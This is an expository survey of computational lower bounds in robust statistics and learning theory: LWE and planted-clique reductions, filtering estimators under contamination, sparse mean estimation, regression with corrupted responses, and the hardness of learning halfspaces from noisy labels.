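Most reductions use a version of LWE in which the solver doesn't have to find the secret. The solver receives a long list of equations and must decide whether the right-hand sides come from a secret, with small errors, or are random numbers. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren, 2023) shows how a learner for halfspaces could be used to decide this. The reduction converts each equation into an input x with a label y. If the right-hand sides are random, the labels are coin tosses, and no hypothesis can have an error below 50%. If there is a secret, the labels follow a pattern of stripes, and some halfspace agrees with them slightly more often than chance, say with an error of 47%.

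An agnostic learner guaranteed to come within one percentage point of the best halfspace can be used to detect whether there is a secret. If there is, its hypothesis will have an error of at most 48%, and otherwise about 50%. Testing the hypothesis on 10,000 fresh examples estimates the error with a standard deviation of half a point, so the test will almost certainly identify the right case. An efficient learner with this guarantee would therefore solve LWE efficiently. The argument holds however the learner works, even if it is a neural network or a method that nobody has invented yet, and the hypothesis need not be a halfspace.

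The conversion is a theorem, but the hardness of LWE is an assumption. Avoiding an assumption would be difficult, since proving that LWE has no polynomial-time algorithm would also prove that P ≠ NP. Besides the failure of attempts to solve LWE, some evidence for its hardness comes from lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding a short step between grid points appears to be very hard when the grid is skewed. Regev proved in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography* that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate versions of this problem on every lattice, including the hardest ones. Later reductions removed the need for a quantum computer.

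The learning theorems rest on different assumptions about how hard LWE is. The cautious assumption is that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it. A stronger one is that solving LWE with ℓ unknowns takes nearly exponential time, for example more than 2^(ℓ^0.99). Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022), in *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE*, describe this as widely believed too. Stronger assumptions give stronger lower bounds for learning.

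In November 2026 Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm that solves some variants of LWE in far less time than that. The coefficients in those variants have extra algebraic structure, which makes encryption faster. The learning theorems use plain LWE, which lacks that structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a panel of cryptographers, Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the theoretical case for cryptography based on them.

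### Where the two methods meet

LWE uses whole numbers, while the data in the problems ahead are mostly Gaussian, so Gupte and colleagues reduce LWE to a continuous version. The solver sees a Gaussian point x in d dimensions and a number b, which is the fractional part of a multiple of w·x plus a little noise, for some secret direction w. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren explain that if one keeps only the points with b close to 0, those points are Gaussian in every direction perpendicular to w but lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along w. This is a hidden-direction distribution in which A looks like a comb. If b were random, the remaining points would be plain Gaussian. So if LWE is hard, no efficient algorithm can tell P_v from a Gaussian for this A.

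The two methods still do not prove the same things, as mixtures of Gaussians show. A learner sees points from a mixture of k Gaussians in d dimensions and must estimate its density. A polynomial number of examples is enough, but the algorithms that Gupte and colleagues knew of run in polynomial time only if k is constant. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart use an A with k humps, which can match 2k − 1 moments, to prove that SQ algorithms need time of the order of d raised to a constant multiple of k, which is more than polynomial whenever k grows with d. Gupte and colleagues rule out every polynomial-time algorithm, but only for larger k. Under the cautious assumption about LWE, k must be at least d raised to a fixed exponent, which can be any positive constant. Under the stronger assumption, k need only grow slightly faster than log d. If k grows more slowly than that, only the SQ bound applies.

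### Planted cliques

The other common starting point for reductions is the planted clique problem. In an example with ten people, a coin toss decides for each of the 45 pairs whether the two know each other. Someone then secretly picks five of the ten and introduces them all to one another. These five form a clique, a group in which everybody knows everybody else, and the task is to find them from the list of who knows whom.

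With N = 1,000,000 people, coin tosses alone almost never produce a clique of more than 2 log₂ N, or about 40. Anyone with unlimited time could therefore find a planted clique of 200, but finding it quickly is much harder. Each member knows about 100 more people than an outsider does, but the number of acquaintances varies by chance with a standard deviation of 500, so counting acquaintances doesn't reveal the members. In a clique of 10,000, the surplus would be 5,000, and counting would find the members at once. More refined methods can find cliques as small as about √N, here 1,000. For smaller ones, Feldman and colleagues knew of nothing faster than trying groups of about 40 people until one turned out to lie inside the clique, and a million people can form about 10¹⁹² such groups. Reyzin wrote in 2020 that nobody had improved on the √N limit in two decades.

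Feldman and colleagues restate a two-sided version of planted clique as an example of Huber contamination. Each training example is a list of N coin tosses. In a fraction k/N of the examples, the same k secret positions all show heads, and the learner has to find those positions. They prove that when k is well below √N, SQ algorithms need on the order of N^(log N) queries if the queries are only as precise as N examples would allow. This proof covers only SQ algorithms, and the hardness of planted clique for efficient algorithms in general is an assumption, like that of LWE.

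Trying groups of 2 log₂ N people also takes on the order of N^(log N) steps. That is more than polynomial but far less than exponential, so a polynomial-time reduction from planted clique cannot show that a learning problem takes exponential time. Researchers use LWE for bounds that strong.

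## How accurately can the mean of contaminated data be estimated efficiently?

For Gaussian data, some efficient algorithms are very nearly as accurate as the Tukey median. The simplest ones are noticeably less accurate, but the way they fail suggests how to improve on them.

Suppose the clean points are standard Gaussian in d = 10,000 dimensions and the attacker controls 10% of the sample. A clean point has 10,000 squared coordinates that average 1, so it lies about √10,000 = 100 from the mean. The attacker puts all its points at (1, 1, …, 1), which is also at distance 100 and only one standard deviation out in each coordinate. A careful attacker would scatter the points slightly so that they aren't identical. The sample mean moves by only 0.1 in each coordinate, but over 10,000 coordinates that is a total distance of 0.1 × 100 = 10 standard deviations. The coordinate-by-coordinate median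 does worse, moving by 0.14 in each coordinate and 14 in total. Discarding distant points first doesn't help, because the clean points are just as far away. Diakonikolas and Kane add that the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can also err by the order of η√d, where η is the contaminated fraction.

### Filtering

The attack does leave a trace in the variance. Project every point onto the direction of (1, 1, …, 1). The clean points land around 0 with variance 1, and the attacker's points all land at 100, so the variance of the whole sample in this direction is about 900. In general, if a fraction η of the points moves the mean by s, those points must lie s/η away on average, which adds about

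η · (s/η)² = s²/η

to the variance in that direction. Outliers scattered in random directions would add little variance in any one of them, but their effects on the mean would also mostly cancel. An algorithm therefore doesn't have to find every outlier, only those that pull the same way. It can find the direction of largest variance quickly, since this is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix.

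Diakonikolas, Kane and their co-authors built their 2016 estimator on this idea, and the iterative version of it goes by the name of filtering. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, sets out one form of it:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining points and find the direction v with the largest variance.
2. If this variance is at most 1 + Cη log(1/η), for a suitable constant C, output the mean.
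3. Otherwise, project the points onto v and find a distance beyond which there are far more points than a Gaussian would put there. Delete all of those points and return to step 1.

For example, a Gaussian puts about 3 of 1,000 points more than three standard deviations from its mean. If a sample of 1,000 has 60 points that far out, deleting them all removes about 3 clean points and 57 bad ones. Every round deletes more bad points than clean ones, so the total number of clean points deleted is less than the number of points the attacker controlled.

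The threshold in step 2 can't be exactly 1, because an attacker who deletes the most extreme η-fraction of the clean points already changes the variance by about η log(1/η). The threshold also determines the accuracy. A shift s goes unnoticed if s²/η is below about η log(1/η), which means that s can be of order η√log(1/η). With the usual sampling error, the total is of order

√(d/n) + η√log(1/η).

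In the example above, the second term is about 0.15, up to a constant factor, where the sample mean was off by 10.

### Hiding a shift from low-order tests

The factor √log(1/η) reflects a weakness of checking only variances. Suppose η = 0.01. The attacker picks a direction, deletes the 1% of clean points that lie furthest above the mean in that direction (beyond 2.33 standard deviations), and replaces them with points 2.68 standard deviations below it. The deletions lower the average square by 0.072, and the new points raise it by 0.01 × 2.68² = 0.072. The variance stays almost exactly 1, so the filter outputs the sample mean, which is now off by 0.053. At this η, no estimator can guarantee an error below 0.025 against an attacker who can both add and remove points.

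A check of third moments would expose this attack, because the data are now lopsided. (With d = 10,000 there are about 170 billion third moments, but that is still a polynomial number.) The attacker can respond by matching higher moments as well. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart worked out how large a shift it can hide in this way. Along the secret direction the clean data have density G(x − s), a Gaussian centred at s. The attacker changes this to

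A(x) = G(x − s) + p(x) for x between −C and C,

and leaves it alone elsewhere. C is about √log(1/s), so the interval contains nearly all the data. The polynomial p has degree m, and its coefficients make the first m moments of A equal to those of a Gaussian centred at 0. Where p is negative the attacker removes clean points, and where it is positive the attacker adds points. For m = 2, p is almost a straight line that slopes downwards, so the attacker thins out the right half of the data and fills in the left.

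Matching more moments requires larger changes. By writing p as a combination of Legendre polynomials, a standard family for working on an interval, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that the attacker has to change a fraction of the data of order s·m²/√log(1/s). With a budget of η, it can therefore hide a shift of order

s = η√log(1/η) / m².

Any test that averages a polynomial of degree m or less then gives the same result as on clean data with mean 0. The hidden-direction argument turns this into a lower bound. To find the shift, an SQ algorithm must either make more than d^m queries or use a tolerance that requires about d^(m/3) examples. For a constant m, the hidden shift is of the same order as the error of filtering. An SQ algorithm that improves on filtering by more than a constant factor therefore needs a number of queries or examples whose exponent in d grows as η shrinks. For an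 error of order η, the attacker can take m of order log^(1/4)(1/η), so the algorithm needs d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η)) queries or examples. According to *SoS Certifiability of Subgaussian Distributions and its Algorithmic Applications* (Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues, 2024), later work found the same barrier for low-degree polynomial tests and sum-of-squares programs.

An algorithm in the same paper as the SQ bound achieves error O(η) in time d^O(√log(1/η)). It starts with ordinary filtering, then checks all moments up to about order √log(1/η). If a moment is far from its Gaussian value, the algorithm constructs a polynomial that takes extreme values on many of the outliers and deletes those points. Eventually the moments match in all but a few directions, and the algorithm searches those directions exhaustively. So the correct exponent of d lies between the fourth root and the square root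 of log(1/η), up to constants.

### The covariance, and the size of the gap

There is a similar gap in estimating the covariance of a Gaussian, where the error is the largest relative error in the variance along any direction. The filter for the mean relies on knowing that the clean variance is 1, and a filter for the covariance similarly relies on knowing the clean fourth moments. For a Gaussian these follow from the variances (in one dimension, the fourth moment is three times the square of the variance), so the algorithm can start from a rough estimate of the covariance and refine it. Its error is of order η log(1/η), while unlimited computation achieves order η. For the lower bound, the attacker starts with clean data that are slightly too narrow along the secret direction and again matches m moments. This can hide an error of order η log(1/η)/m⁴, so achieving an error of order η again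 requires SQ complexity d^Ω(log^(1/4)(1/η)).

These factors grow very slowly as η falls:

| η | Factor for the mean, √ln(1/η) | Factor for the covariance, ln(1/η) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 | 13.8 |

A defender with Gaussian data loses little by filtering when estimating the mean. The factor is no larger than the constants that such theorems usually leave unspecified, and it matters only when the sampling error √(d/n) is below η, which requires more than d/η² examples. With d = 10,000, that is 100 million examples at η = 0.01 and 10¹⁶ at η = 10⁻⁶. The slower algorithm also still runs in time polynomial in d for any fixed η, and the gap becomes super-polynomial only as η tends to zero.

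### An attacker who can only add points

The lower bound for the mean depends on the attacker's ability to remove clean points. Suppose that a Huber attacker wants to hide a shift s in the clean data. Its points need an average of −s(1 − η)/η along the secret direction to bring the overall mean back to 0. Their average square must be at least the square of this number. If the overall variance is also to equal 1, this forces

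s ≤ η/√(1 − η).

At η = 0.01 the limit is 0.010, whereas the attacker above achieved a shift of 0.053 by also deleting points. So under Huber contamination, an attacker who matches even two moments can't hide a shift of larger order than η.

Ordinary filtering still doesn't achieve error O(η) against this attacker. Junk placed about √log(1/η) standard deviations out along one direction raises the variance noticeably, but it sits among the clean points in the tail, and the filter can't delete it without deleting too many of them. In *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, Diakonikolas and colleagues instead examine on the order of log(1/η) perpendicular directions at once. A clean point may well be that far out in one direction, but it is very unlikely to be that far out in many. Once the algorithm deletes the points that are far out in many directions, outliers can still do damage only in a small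 subspace. The algorithm searches this subspace exhaustively, which takes time exponential in log(1/η) and therefore polynomial in 1/η. For small η, the error of the resulting mean estimate is within a factor of about √2 of the floor, and the total running time is polynomial in d and 1/η. For the covariance, their algorithm also achieves error O(η), but its running time is quasi-polynomial in 1/η, and they left open whether this could be made polynomial.

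In this theorem the attacker may inspect the clean points before choosing its own, whereas the attacker in the SQ bound knows only their distribution. The attacker's ability to remove clean points, rather than to inspect them, therefore makes the Gaussian mean harder to estimate efficiently.

### Clean data that are not Gaussian

Up to constants, filtering also reaches the floors given earlier for weaker assumptions, which are √η if the clean data have bounded variance and η√log(1/η) if they have thin tails and a known covariance. The gap between efficient algorithms and unlimited computation is larger when the covariance is unknown but the clean data satisfy a stronger condition than bounded variance. If the p-th moments are bounded, unlimited computation achieves error of order η^(1−1/p). For p = 4 this is η^(3/4), or 0.03 at η = 0.01, compared with 0.1 for √η.

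Hopkins and Li (2019), in *How Hard is Robust Mean Estimation?*, asked whether efficient algorithms could exploit these conditions. No efficient algorithm was then known to beat √η for every distribution with bounded p-th moments. To do so by the existing approach, an algorithm would have to certify that the fourth moment, say, is small in every direction. Computing an eigenvector is enough for variances, but fourth moments appear to be much harder. Even a crude version of the task is to distinguish data whose moments up to order 100, for example, are like a Gaussian's in every direction from data with a very large fourth moment in some direction. Hopkins and Li show that this is as hard as a graph problem called small-set expansion, which Prasad Raghavendra and David Steurer conjectured to be NP-hard. If the graph represents friendships, the problem is to decide whether some small group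 has nearly all its friendships inside the group, or whether every group of that size has nearly all of them with outsiders.

This result leaves room for an algorithm that avoids such certificates. Hopkins and Li's second result covers every efficient algorithm, but for a different class of distributions, which they call resilient. The mean of a resilient distribution moves little when any small fraction of its probability is discarded. An efficient algorithm that beat √η on all such distributions, even against only a Huber attacker, would refute a stronger conjecture in which the close-knit group, if there is one, is unique. Hopkins and Li introduced this conjecture themselves and call it nonstandard, so their result is weaker evidence than a reduction from an established problem would be.

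The gap for bounded moments was shown through reductions because a statistical query (SQ) lower bound could not have established it. A polynomial number of queries, with tolerances achievable on real data, provides enough information for the optimal error. The known ways of computing the estimate from the answers take exponential time, but SQ lower bounds apply only to the number and precision of the queries, not to that computation.

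Efficient algorithms can do better than √η when the distribution is sub-Gaussian, meaning that all its moments grow no faster than a Gaussian's. They use sum-of-squares certificates, which prove that a moment is below some bound in every direction v by writing the difference between the bound and the moment as a sum of squares of polynomials in v, which is never negative. Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues proved that all sub-Gaussian distributions have such certificates, though many specialists had expected some to lack them. This yields error of order η^(1−1/k) for any fixed k, with data and running time polynomial in d and 1/η. The result is consistent with Hopkins and Li, whose hard examples can have any fixed number of well-behaved moments but not all of them.

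However, SQ bounds suggest that efficient algorithms need more examples to be more accurate, with d^Ω(k) examples required for error η^(1−1/k). At η = 0.01, ignoring constants, this error is 0.1 for k = 2, 0.03 for k = 4 and 0.016 for k = 10. When the attacker controls nearly half the data, *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses the same certificates to achieve the optimal error for sub-Gaussian data, of order √log(1/(1 − 2η)), in quasi-polynomial time.

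### Data that go missing

In a recent model called realizable contamination, the attacker can hide points but can't add or alter any. The attacker chooses the probability that each point x goes missing, which may depend on x but can't exceed η. The learner sees that a point is missing but not its value. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) gives the example of questionnaires, which people with depression are more likely to leave incomplete.

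With enough data, the error now tends to zero, even if η is above one half. Hiding points can lower the density anywhere by at most a factor of 1 − η, but the densities of two Gaussians with different means differ by a larger and larger factor further from the centre. If η = 0.1 and the means are 0.025 apart, the attacker can make the two distributions look the same only up to about 4.2 standard deviations from the centre. About one point in 40,000 lies further out, so the learner needs a lot of data to tell the distributions apart.

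*High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (Verchand, Pensia and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a fixed η, a learner with unlimited time needs roughly d·e^(1/s²) examples to reach error s, while efficient algorithms of the kinds studied in the paper need roughly d^(1/s²). For d = 1,000 and s = 0.5, these would be about 55,000 and 10¹² examples if the hidden constants were 1.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas prove a similar SQ bound, again with a hidden direction. Their attacker uses half of its allowed contamination to make the data match a standard Gaussian exactly over a long interval, then corrects the remaining small differences in the moments by hiding slightly more or fewer points near the centre. Both papers give algorithms that nearly match the bounds. The gap applies to errors well below η, which no learner can achieve under Huber contamination. For errors well above η, existing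 robust estimators are enough.

Verchand and colleagues find a similar gap for estimating the covariance, where efficient algorithms need d^(1/s) examples, but almost no gap for linear regression. Even if the attacker sees both the inputs and the response before choosing what to hide, minimising a simple convex function comes close to the best possible error in polynomial time.

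## When does contamination raise the amount of data needed?

Contamination limits how accurately a Gaussian mean can be estimated, but it hardly changes the amount of data needed, even for an efficient method such as filtering. In some other problems, efficient algorithms seem to need far more examples once an attacker has corrupted a few of them, although a learner with unlimited time does not.

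### A mean with few non-zero coordinates

Suppose each example has d = 1,000,000 coordinates, and the learner knows that only k = 100 of them have a non-zero mean, but not which ones. With clean data, it can average each coordinate and keep the 100 largest averages. Each average has a chance error of about 1/√n, and the largest of a million such errors is about √(2 ln d), or 5.3, times as big. Over 100 coordinates, the squared errors total on the order of (k log d)/n. The learner therefore needs on the order of k log d examples (here about 1,400, up to a constant factor) instead of a million.

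With unlimited computing time, about as many examples are enough for contaminated data as for clean data. The learner can take medians along many directions, as it would to estimate an ordinary mean, but it only needs to consider directions with few non-zero coordinates. There are few enough of these directions that k log d examples keep all the medians accurate at once.

Filtering fails at this sample size because with 1,400 examples in a million dimensions, chance alone produces directions in which the sample variance is over 700. The filter would have to consider only sparse directions, and there are about 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 coordinates out of a million.

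For example, suppose the clean mean is 0.05 in each of the 100 secret coordinates, which gives it length 0.5. A Huber attacker with 10% of the data adds points whose mean is −0.45 in the same coordinates. Every coordinate then averages 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.45 = 0, so the averages can't be used to identify the secret coordinates. However, the variance along the secret direction is 3.25 instead of 1. With 2,500 clean examples, the sample variance is unlikely to exceed 2.9 along any of the 10⁴⁴² candidate directions, so an exhaustive search would find the secret direction by its larger variance.

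A faster method is to look at pairs of coordinates. Two secret coordinates tend to be low together, in the attacker's points, which gives them a covariance of 0.0225. But there are half a trillion pairs, and the largest covariance that arises among them by chance is about 7.3/√n. The secret pairs stand out only when n is above 100,000 or so. In general, if the mean has length s, the covariance of a secret pair is about s²/(ηk), and this method needs about

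k²η²/s⁴

examples, times a factor of order log d. If s is of the same order as η, that is k² log d/η², compared with k log d/η² for unlimited computation.

Known efficient algorithms with provable guarantees also use about k² log d examples. If k is larger than √d, then k² is larger than d, and the learner does better to ignore the sparsity. Li gave such an algorithm in *Robust Sparse Estimation Tasks in High Dimensions* (2017), and *Computationally Efficient Robust Estimation of Sparse Functionals* (2017) used a similar one in a framework that also covers sparse covariances and regression. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) improved the accuracy by removing the factor √log(1/η) when the attacker can only add points. Li conjectured that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the step from k to k².

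Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved a version of this conjecture for SQ algorithms, using the attack just described. The problem again has a hidden direction v, now determined by a set of k coordinates. Two such directions are nearly perpendicular if their sets hardly overlap, and v·v′ is then close to 1/k, compared with about 1/√d for general directions. The attacker matches only the first moment, so the correlation between two candidates is of order (v·v′)², or 1/k². An SQ algorithm needs a tolerance of about 1/k to detect that, which requires about k² examples. The precise theorem is somewhat weaker and holds for any constant c between 0 and 1, with a contamination rate of k^(−c/4) and a mean of length 1. An SQ algorithm that gets within 1/2 of the mean must then either make d^Ω(ck^c) queries or use a tolerance that requires about k^(2−3c) examples.

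### Turning a graph into contaminated data

*Reducibility and Statistical-Computational Gaps from Secret Leakage* (Brennan and Bresler, 2020) gives evidence that covers every polynomial-time algorithm. It reduces a variant of planted clique to sparse mean estimation. The variant starts with a table whose rows are one group of people and whose columns are another. A coin toss fills each entry, and heads means that the two people know each other. Someone then secretly picks some rows and some columns and turns every entry where they cross to heads. The solver is told that the columns come in blocks of equal size, each containing exactly one secret column.

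The reduction makes each row of the table into a coordinate and each column into a training example, so that the secret rows become the k coordinates with a non-zero mean. It has three main steps:

1. Replace each coin toss with a Gaussian number. For heads, draw from a Gaussian centred at a small positive number a. For tails, draw from a distribution chosen so that an even mixture of the two is almost exactly a standard Gaussian. A fair coin toss then becomes a standard Gaussian number, while an entry that is certain to be heads becomes one with mean a.
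2. Within each row, multiply each block of numbers by a fixed matrix, which spreads the one raised mean over the whole block. Add some fresh noise so that the results are independent again.
3. Shuffle the columns, keep a random selection of them and hand them to the learner as training examples.

The attack comes from the matrix in step 2. For a block of three columns, it is, up to scaling,

(−2, 1, 1), (1, −2, 1), (1, 1, −2).

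Suppose the middle column is secret. The multiplication changes the means of the three numbers in every secret row from (0, a, 0) to (a, −2a, a), because all secret rows share the same secret column. Two of the three examples now have a sparse mean with small positive entries, and the third has a mean twice as long in the opposite direction. This is the earlier attack with η = 1/3. In the other rows, and everywhere in a table with no planted entries, the numbers are pure noise. An efficient learner that could estimate the mean of the majority would therefore detect the planted entries. For other contamination rates and larger blocks, Brennan and Bresler build suitable matrices from the geometry of finite fields.

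The contamination has to come from the clique, so that the reduction runs without information about which examples are corrupted. If a simpler reduction planted a sparse mean in all the examples and then corrupted some at random, it could also label the corrupted ones. The learner would then have a clean problem, which is easy to solve, so the reduction would not prove hardness.

The matrices must also preserve as much of the signal as possible. Brennan and Bresler measure the signal by adding up the squares of the means. The table has k secret rows and at most about √n secret columns, since with more the planted entries would be easy to find, so its total is at most about k√n, ignoring logarithmic factors. The training set's total is about ns²/η. The two totals are equal when n = k²η²/s⁴, which is also the number of examples at which pairs of coordinates begin to reveal the secret. If the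 planted problem is hard and k is well below √d, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the mean to within s from fewer examples than this, up to logarithmic factors.

That assumption goes beyond the usual one about planted cliques because of the hint. Brennan and Bresler point out that the hint gives very little information about where the planted entries are, and they show that SQ algorithms and low-degree polynomials fail on the problem, but they do not derive its hardness from that of ordinary planted clique. *Sparse Mean Estimation in Adversarial Settings via Incremental Learning* (2023) accordingly says the k² conjecture is neither proved nor refuted.

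The two lower bounds describe how the number of examples needed grows with k, but neither is precise enough to confirm the figure of 100,000 for k = 100. In that example, k²η²/s⁴ is 1,600, which is less than the 2,500 examples that exhaustive search uses. Most of the difference between 1,600 and 100,000 comes from the logarithmic factor that the reduction leaves out.

Brennan and Bresler find the same threshold for linear regression, where each example has a response y equal to β·x plus noise and the learner must find a vector β with only k non-zero coordinates. On clean data, a standard method, the LASSO, needs on the order of k log d examples. Their theorem for contaminated data requires k to be below n^(1/6), which they think is a limitation of the proof. This condition effectively restricts the result to contamination rates between about n^(−1/2) and n^(−1/3), or 0.1% to 1% for a million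 examples.

### Covariances and tests

A quadratic gap also appears without sparsity, when the task is to estimate the variance of a Gaussian in every direction to within a factor of two. About d examples are enough if the data are clean, or if they are contaminated but computation time is unlimited. Known efficient robust algorithms use about d², which for d = 1,000 is a million examples instead of a thousand, up to constants. These algorithms control the total error over all entries of the covariance matrix, which takes d² examples even with clean data. The task does not require such a strong guarantee, so an efficient algorithm that uses fewer examples might exist.

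Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that SQ algorithms essentially cannot avoid needing more data when the data are contaminated. Suppose the clean data have variance 0.4 along a secret direction and 1 in all the others. An attacker who controls 10% of the data adds two equal clusters, each with variance 1, centred 2.3 above and 2.3 below the mean along the secret direction. The overall variance in that direction is then about 1, and by symmetry the first and third moments are zero, so the attack is first detectable in the fourth moments. By the rule for hidden directions, when the first m = 3 moments match, an algorithm needs d^((m+1)/2) = d² examples. The theorem itself gives a lower bound of d^(2−5c) examples for any constant c below 1/6, unless the algorithm makes a number of queries exponential in d^(c/3). It applies even at contamination rates as low as c/ln d.

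In these problems, a learner with unlimited time needs no more data when some of it is contaminated, but it does need more if the task is only to decide whether a Gaussian has mean zero or a mean of length at least s. With clean data this takes about √d/s² examples, far fewer than estimating the mean, because the learner does not have to find the mean's direction. But if an attacker may contaminate even a fraction s/100 of the data in the second case, Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart prove that every algorithm, however slow, needs on the order of d examples for a fixed s. The method that works on clean data fails because the attacker can bring the overall mean back to zero. For d = 1,000,000, the number of examples needed rises from about 1,000 to about 1,000,000, up to constants.

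### When most of the data are bad

If the attacker controls more than half of the data, the learner usually cannot give a single reliable answer. Suppose the clean fraction α is 20%. The attacker can divide its 80% into four data sets, each as plausible as the real one but with a different mean. The learner cannot tell which of the five is genuine, but it can return a short list of candidates, one of which is close to the truth. This is called list-decodable learning, and Moses Charikar and colleagues showed in 2017 that it can be done efficiently for the mean of a distribution with bounded variance.

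Regression appears to be much harder. When only a fraction α of the examples follow y = β·x plus a little noise, the learner must return a short list that contains a vector close to β. With unlimited time, a number of examples polynomial in d and 1/α is enough. In 2021 Diakonikolas, Kane and three colleagues proved an SQ lower bound of d^poly(1/α), where the exponent of d grows as a power of 1/α. The attacker chooses its inputs so that, among all examples with any given response y, the inputs along β match many moments of a Gaussian. A smaller α gives the attacker more freedom, so it can match more moments. The known algorithms also take d^poly(1/α) time.

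An attacker who cannot see the inputs is far weaker. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, study d-dimensional Gaussian inputs x and responses y = β·x + z, where the error z is independent of x. The error is exactly zero with probability α and can otherwise follow any distribution. The learner can recover β exactly, even if nearly all the responses are wrong. With unlimited time, it can search for a vector that fits more than d examples perfectly, which takes about d/α examples. Known efficient algorithms need about d/α². If the clean responses also contained a little random noise, every algorithm would need about d/α², so the gap exists only because the clean responses are exact.

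Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues conjecture that efficient algorithms cannot succeed with fewer than about d/α² examples. They prove that an efficient SQ algorithm needs about √d/α², up to logarithmic factors. Gaussian errors would hide a short β well, but they are never exactly zero, so the proof rounds them to an evenly spaced grid. With a spacing of 0.025, about 1% of the errors are exactly zero, and the low moments of the rounded errors are still almost those of a Gaussian. The bound shows that the 1/α² dependence is unavoidable for efficient SQ algorithms. However, when α is above about 1/√d, the bound is lower than the d/α examples that any algorithm needs. A better bound would need a different construction, because √d/α² examples are enough to detect β efficiently in this one.

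Compton and Schramm examined the case where the bad responses have Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1 in *Algorithms for adaptive and heteroskedastic linear regression at the computational threshold* (August 2026). They prove that the usual efficient approach, minimising a convex function of the errors such as the sum of their absolute values, cannot recover β exactly with far fewer than √(dn) clean examples among n. Their algorithm needs only about d^(3/4)n^(1/4) clean examples, which corresponds to n of about d/α^(4/3).

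The algorithm starts from a candidate for β and considers only examples that the candidate fits within some margin. If the candidate is correct, positive and negative errors balance. Otherwise, the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by the sign of its error, points roughly from the candidate towards β. The algorithm moves in that direction and repeats, using several margins at once. It also works when every response has its own unknown noise level, as in data gathered from sources of uneven quality.

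The table gives the number of clean examples needed among n = 1,000,000 with d = 100, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

| | Errors of any shape | Gaussian errors |
|---|---|---|
| Enough with unlimited time | 101 | 101 |
| Enough for known efficient algorithms | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Proved necessary for efficient SQ algorithms | 3,200 | 1,000 |
| Conjectured necessary for all efficient algorithms | 10,000 | 1,000 |

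Compton and Schramm's algorithm does not refute the version of the conjecture that allows errors of any shape, because an attacker can choose errors that are harder to handle than Gaussian ones. For Gaussian errors, their SQ bound nearly matches their algorithm, though the proof adds a tiny amount of noise to the clean responses for technical reasons. Compton and Schramm know of no polynomial-time algorithm that works with between 101 and 1,000 clean examples, and they conjecture that none exists.

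## Why are halfspaces hard to learn from corrupted labels?

A halfspace is one of the simplest classifiers. A spam filter of this kind gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in an email, and marks the email as spam if the total exceeds a threshold. With clean labels, efficient algorithms can learn any halfspace, whatever distribution the inputs come from. But if an attacker can change even 1% of the labels, it appears that no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to do noticeably better than guessing, however many examples it gets.

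### One wrong label

With clean labels, the learner can use linear programming, which finds numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Suppose the filter has weights w₁ for "invoice" and w₂ for "meeting" and a threshold θ. A spam email that contains "invoice" twice and "meeting" once gives the inequality 2w₁ + w₂ > θ. An honest email with the same word counts gives 2w₁ + w₂ < θ. Any weights and threshold that satisfy all the inequalities fit the sample, and polynomial-time algorithms can find them.

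A single wrong label can make the inequalities contradictory. The linear program then has no solution, and the learner doesn't know which inequality to drop. If it knows that exactly one of 1,000 labels is wrong, it can leave out each example in turn and solve 1,000 linear programs. If 50 are wrong, there are about 10⁸⁵ sets of 50 to leave out. (In one or two dimensions the learner could instead try every way of splitting the points, but the number of splits grows roughly like n^d.)

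A common remedy is to allow violations but penalize them in proportion to their size, which keeps the problem convex and therefore easy to solve. Support vector machines, for instance, assign each example a penalty of max(0, 1 − y(w·x)). But because the penalty grows with distance, a few mislabeled points far from the boundary can outweigh many correctly labeled ones. Suppose 990 one-dimensional inputs lie at 1 or −1, with their signs as labels, and ten lie at 1,000 with the wrong label −1. If the threshold is fixed at 0, the weight that minimizes the total penalty is −0.001, which fits the ten wrong labels and misclassifies the other 990 examples.

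Efficient algorithms can tolerate very small amounts of noise. In d = 100 dimensions, 500 clean examples are enough to find a halfspace that predicts much better than guessing. If 1% of labels are wrong, about one in 150 batches of that size is entirely clean, so the learner can run linear programming on many batches and test the results on fresh data. In 10,000 dimensions it would need batches of 50,000, and the chance that a batch is clean at the same noise rate is about 10⁻²¹⁸. In general, this method works only when OPT, the error of the best halfspace, is at most about (log d)/d. In *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces*, Daniely (2015) knew of no efficient algorithm with a non-trivial guarantee above that level.

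### When the answer must be a halfspace

Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues (2006), in *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces*, proved that for any positive constants η and δ, it is NP-hard to find a halfspace that is correct on a fraction 1/2 + δ of the examples, even if some halfspace is correct on 1 − η of them. A learner can always reach 1/2 by giving every input the more common label. Guruswami and Raghavendra independently proved the same hardness result, even when every coordinate is 0 or 1. The best earlier result, by Bshouty and Burroughs, showed only that it is hard to come within a factor of 84/85 of the best agreement.

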